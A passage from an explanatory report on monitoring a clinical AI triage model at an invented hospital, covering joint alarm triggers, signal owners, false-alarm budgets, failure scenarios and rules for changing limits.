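If the true accepted-error rate is still 4%, a sample reaches the limit of 18 by chance in 5.9% of months, and both samples do so in 0.35%. If the true rate is 8%, both samples reach 18 in 85% of months. A single sample with a limit of 23 would have a similar false-alarm rate but would detect the rise in only 61% of months. While the true rate stays at 4%, the second sample adds an average of 18 labels a month. The trigger is slow near the tolerable rate of 6%, where it leads to action in just over a quarter of months.

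### Six signals and their owners

The hospital also tracks six separate signals, which help it find the cause of a joint alarm and may give earlier notice. It measures input shift with the population stability index (PSI) of the model's most important inputs. Coverage is the share of patients needing urgent help whose prediction set includes "urgent". The planted cases include both right and wrong outputs, but the catch rate covers only the wrong ones.

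| Signal | Baseline | Warning limit | Action limit | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | Outside 0.87–1.13 | Outside 0.80–1.20 | 900 labels |
| Coverage in the event class | 90% | Below 86% | Below 83% | 180 urgent patients |
| Input shift (PSI) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 700 cases |
| Acceptance when wrong | 40% | 50% | 55% | 90 wrong outputs |
| Catch rate on planted cases | 65% | Below 57% | Below 50% | 100 planted errors |
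| Median decision time | 40 seconds | Below 30 seconds | Below 20 seconds | 700 cases |

The hospital checks input shift and decision time weekly. The other four measures need about three months of data. The hospital sets the action limit for acceptance when wrong at 55%, below the tolerable 60%, so that it detects a true rate of 60% in 83% of quarters.

A named person has to respond to each signal. IHI's division of responsibility among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional provides most of the owners:

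| Signal | Owner | Deadline (working days) | Default action at the action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Data scientist | 5 | Test a recalibrated version in shadow mode |
| Coverage in the event class | Data scientist | 2 | Stop showing prediction sets |
| Input shift | IT lead | 2 | Find the changed input and label more affected cases |
| Acceptance when wrong | Clinical lead | 5 | Ask nurses for a judgement before showing the output |
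| Catch rate on planted cases | Clinical lead | 5 | The same, with retraining on missed cases |
| Median decision time | Clinical lead | 5 | Check staffing and the display, and double the labels |
| Joint trigger | Medical director | 1 | Restrict or suspend the model |

Each row has only one owner because two might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*) noticed this risk between two designated overseers of a hiring system when they applied their template for human oversight and wrote down the roles.

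### The false-alarm budget

Suppose the hospital had simply checked all six signals every week, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, for a total of 312 checks a year. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³¹² ≈ 96%, and staff would soon come to expect alarms to be false.

The hospital can instead fix the total chance of a false alarm in a year, say at 10%, and divide it among the checks, but this delays detection. The next table assumes a fault that moves a signal's weekly reading by twice its normal standard deviation. Averaging four weekly readings halves the standard deviation, so the same fault moves the four-week average by four times the average's standard deviation.

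| Checks on each of six signals | False-alarm rate per check | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, no shared budget | 1% | 96% | 2.7 weeks |
| Weekly, shared budget of 10% | 0.034% | 10% | 12 weeks |
| Every four weeks, shared budget of 10% | 0.135% | 10% | 4.8 weeks |

For a fault of this size, fewer checks on more data work much better than frequent, very strict ones. But a sudden fault that moves the weekly reading by five standard deviations would usually trigger the strict weekly check after one week, while the four-weekly check would take four weeks.

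Giving one signal a larger share of the budget delays detection by the others only slightly. If one signal receives half of the budget and the other five share the rest, the average detection time in the four-weekly scheme falls to 4.4 weeks for that signal and rises to 5.0 weeks for the others. The hospital can therefore favour the signal closest to patient harm.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off in simulations of risk models for 16 diseases, using cumulative-sum charts. Doubling the alarm limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring windows, and the charts detected the change in 38 of 48 runs, down from 41. The average delays exclude runs in which the chart missed the change, so they understate how much the higher limit slows detection.

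Even with that limit, a false alarm came once every 52 windows on average. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) approximates the chance of a false alarm within t checks as 1 − exp(−t/L), where L is the average number of checks before a false alarm. With weekly windows and L = 52, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 63%. To reduce it to 10%, L would have to be about 494 weeks.

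The invented hospital's action limits fit its 10% budget. Over a year, the joint trigger contributes about 4 percentage points, the observed-to-expected ratio at most 1.1, coverage 0.8, acceptance when wrong 0.8, and planted cases 0.3. The total of about 7% is an upper bound, because several signals share the same labels. With 700 cases a week, chance alone would almost never push input shift or decision time to their limits, but a winter outbreak or staff shortage could. So the hospital should check those two limits against a full year of past data before launch.

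These rates hold only if the baselines are correct. If nurses were unusually careful during the first three months because the tool was new, later readings could cross the limits without any decline from normal practice.

Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the share of alarms that are false, which may suit a hospital with many models and subgroups. They also describe trade-offs among false alarms, detection delay, the number of labels and the detail of subgroup analysis. To get the same protection for each of ten wards, the invented hospital would need roughly ten times as many labels.

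### Comparison with an alert budget

The false-alarm budget protects the people who monitor the model. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* proposes a separate budget for the clinicians who use it. Before deployment, the hospital sets an expected number of alerts per clinician per shift and an acceptable alert-to-action ratio. If alerts keep rising without a matching rise in clinical action, the hospital must retune the model, redesign the workflow or consider withdrawing the tool. The proposal is conceptual and untested, and two of its four authors work for a company that makes diagnostic software.

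The invented plan lacks an alert budget, which would set a limit on flags per shift. The model produces 22 flags a day, so the one outreach nurse on each of three shifts receives about seven. If someone lowered the model's threshold and flags doubled, the nurse might become less thorough before any reliance measure had enough data to show it. Checking flags against a limit of ten per shift would reveal the extra workload within days.

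Like the override rate, the alert-to-action ratio does not show whether people acted correctly. If nurses responded to every flag, the ratio would be perfect, even though 180 of the month's 660 flags were wrong. The ratio also leaves out the 120 patients the model failed to flag. A hospital cannot choose a sensible ratio by copying common practice either, because practice varies widely. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

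### Four scenarios

The hospital should check its labels before blaming the model or the nurses. If the reviewing clinicians have become stricter about what counts as urgent, the measured error rate will rise even if nothing else has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the same problem with automated judges of clinical AI and recommends two checks. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled cases shows whether the judge has changed, and having clinicians review fresh cases shows whether it is still reliable for current patients. Here, the reviewers could relabel 40 old cases, and a second clinician could independently label 40 new ones.

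If the labels hold up, the combination of readings suggests where to look:

| Scenario | Readings | First checks | Interim safeguard | Fallback's own risk | Condition for return to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model worse, reliance sound | Model error 18%, acceptance when wrong 44%, planted catch rate 65% | Missing inputs, software changes, errors by ward and hour | Shadow mode for affected cases | Nurses may be out of practice without the model | At most 36 wrong outputs in 300 shadow cases |
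| Model sound, reliance worse | Model error 10%, acceptance when wrong 68%, planted catch rate 45% | Staffing, new starters, display changes | Judgement before advice | Slower decisions | Both reliance measures back within their warning limits |
| Both worse | Model error 20%, acceptance when wrong 70%, planted catch rate 45% | Labels and inputs, then staffing and training | Suspension, with extra staff | More work and unaided mistakes | The model passes in shadow mode, then one ward tries it |
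| Both stable, inputs shifted | Usual error and acceptance, PSI 0.18 | Which input changed, and for which patients | More labels from the affected group | Harm may continue while labels arrive | At most 21 wrong outputs in 150 cases from that group |

In the first scenario, the accepted-error rate is 7.9%. Nurses also reject 5% of correct outputs, so they are wrong in 12% of cases. This is the same rate as without the model, so suspending it everywhere would not reduce wrong decisions. Suppose the first checks show that a new laboratory system delivers results late at night, when a third of the cases occur. The model's error rate is 34% at night and still 10% by day. If the hospital runs the model in shadow mode only at night, and nurses working alone are still wrong in 12% of cases, the overall rate of wrong decisions falls to 9.7%, or from 360 a month to 290.

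The planted cases help distinguish this scenario from a decline in the nurses' judgement. Acceptance of wrong outputs has risen from 40% to 44%, but the nurses still catch 65% of planted errors. The new errors may be harder to recognise.

In the second scenario, nurses accept the model's errors in 6.8% of cases. If they now reject only 3% of its correct outputs, they are wrong in 9.5% of cases. Suspending a sound model would raise that to 12%, or about 75 more wrong decisions a month. The hospital therefore keeps the model and asks nurses to record their own judgement before they see its output. At 30 seconds per case, this takes 50 minutes a day across the hospital. Patients in obvious danger should be exempt from this step.

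*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a simpler sequence, in which a breach leads to revalidation in silent mode and then rollback if the problem persists. That would work in the first scenario. In the second, revalidation would show nothing wrong with the model, and the hospital might put it back into use without addressing the nurses' over-reliance.

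When both parts are worse, accepted errors reach 14%, and nurses are wrong in about 16% of cases. Suspension is then clearly better, even if their unaided error rate has risen from 12% to 15% since the shadow period. Once the model is repaired, the hospital tests it in shadow mode on 300 labelled cases. A model with its original 10% error rate has an 89% chance of passing, compared with 8% for one that is still wrong in 15% of cases. The shadow test cannot show whether the nurses have improved, so they must also meet the planted-case limit. For the first month, nurses on the first ward to resume use give their own judgement before seeing the model's advice.

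The fourth scenario might arise when a new surgical ward opens and supplies 15% of all cases. If the model were wrong in 20% of those cases, its overall error rate would be only 11.5%, which a monthly sample of 300 could not reliably distinguish from 10%. The hospital therefore labels 150 cases from the new ward. A ward with the usual 10% error rate would meet the return condition about 95% of the time, while one with a 20% error rate would meet it about 4% of the time. If the ward passes, the hospital adds its patients to the reference data for input shift. If it fails, the model returns to shadow mode in that ward.

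### Fixed triggers against discretion

A committee that examines a bad month without fixed triggers can almost always find an innocent explanation. It could attribute twenty accepted errors to a busy winter, new nurses or bad luck. But if the true rate is still 4%, two consecutive months with 18 or more should occur only about once in 24 years. With a trigger set in advance, the committee has to consider how unlikely its explanation is. The risks Gaube and colleagues list in their radiology example include the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept poor performance as normal.

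However, people can game fixed numbers. If the clinical lead could dispute labels after learning which outputs the nurses had accepted, the lead could remove three of the 20 accepted errors and bring the count below 18. Nurses could also raise their catch rate by rejecting more outputs, both correct and incorrect, as airport screeners can by flagging more bags.

Publishing individual scores makes this more tempting. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the clinic operator Penda showed clinicians how often their visits ended with a red alert from its AI assistant still in place, and how they ranked among their peers. This encouraged clinicians to use the assistant's advice, and Penda's leaders also discussed real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. But a clinician can also improve that score by over-relying on the assistant and following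 a mistaken alert. The assistant uses a language model, but showing clinicians their override rates for a classifier would create the same incentive.

A numeric trigger can also be wrong for a particular system. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* reports that about 59% of laboratories worldwide apply the same control rule to every test, regardless of how well each test performs. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* concludes that choosing what to measure by deliberation alone, without a numeric trigger, avoids false precision but may be less consistent and harder to audit.

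Gaube and colleagues' framework includes both interventions set in advance by policy and interventions that experts decide on as a problem arises. In the radiology example, radiologists are free to accept or reject each output, while senior clinicians follow predefined governance processes when they restrict or suspend the tool. The example gives no numerical limits, so senior clinicians could still disagree about whether a change is large enough to act on. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests numerical alerts, such as a PSI above 0.25 or an accuracy gap above 10% between subgroups, and leaves the choice of remedy to a multidisciplinary review.

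The hypothetical hospital should set the obligation to respond and the minimum safeguard in advance, and let experts diagnose the problem and choose the remedy. Experts may act before a signal reaches its limit, for example after one alarming death. They may delay a default action only if it would endanger patients, as a full suspension might on a night with too few staff. The medical director then records the reason, someone outside the project must agree, and the delay ends after 14 days.

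### Changing a limit after a breach

Limits need updating. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. The danger is that a team will raise a limit because it has just crossed it. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* argues, for a different technology, that change control should be "planned rather than improvised", so the hospital writes the procedure into the plan before launch:

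1. The owner completes the response to any open breach under the old limit.
2. Whoever proposes the change states the new false-alarm rate and the new chance of detecting a given decline, and lists the past alarms that the new limit would have missed.
3. Someone who does not run or supervise the model approves the change.
4. The new limit applies only to cases after a fixed future date. For the first three months, the hospital reports results under both limits.

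Suppose the clinical lead is tired of false warnings and wants to raise the joint limit from 18 to 21 accepted errors in each sample. False warnings would fall from 5.9% of months to 1%. But if the true accepted-error rate were 8%, the chance of action in a given month would also fall, from 85% to 59%. The approver can decide whether avoiding about one false warning every 20 months is worth the slower detection.

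The tolerable rate of 6% is a judgement about harm, so only the board can change it. False warnings don't justify a change, but new evidence about harm could. If a larger review found that one accepted error in 90 was serious, instead of one in 60, the same tolerance of one more harmed patient a month would allow 210 accepted errors, or 7%.
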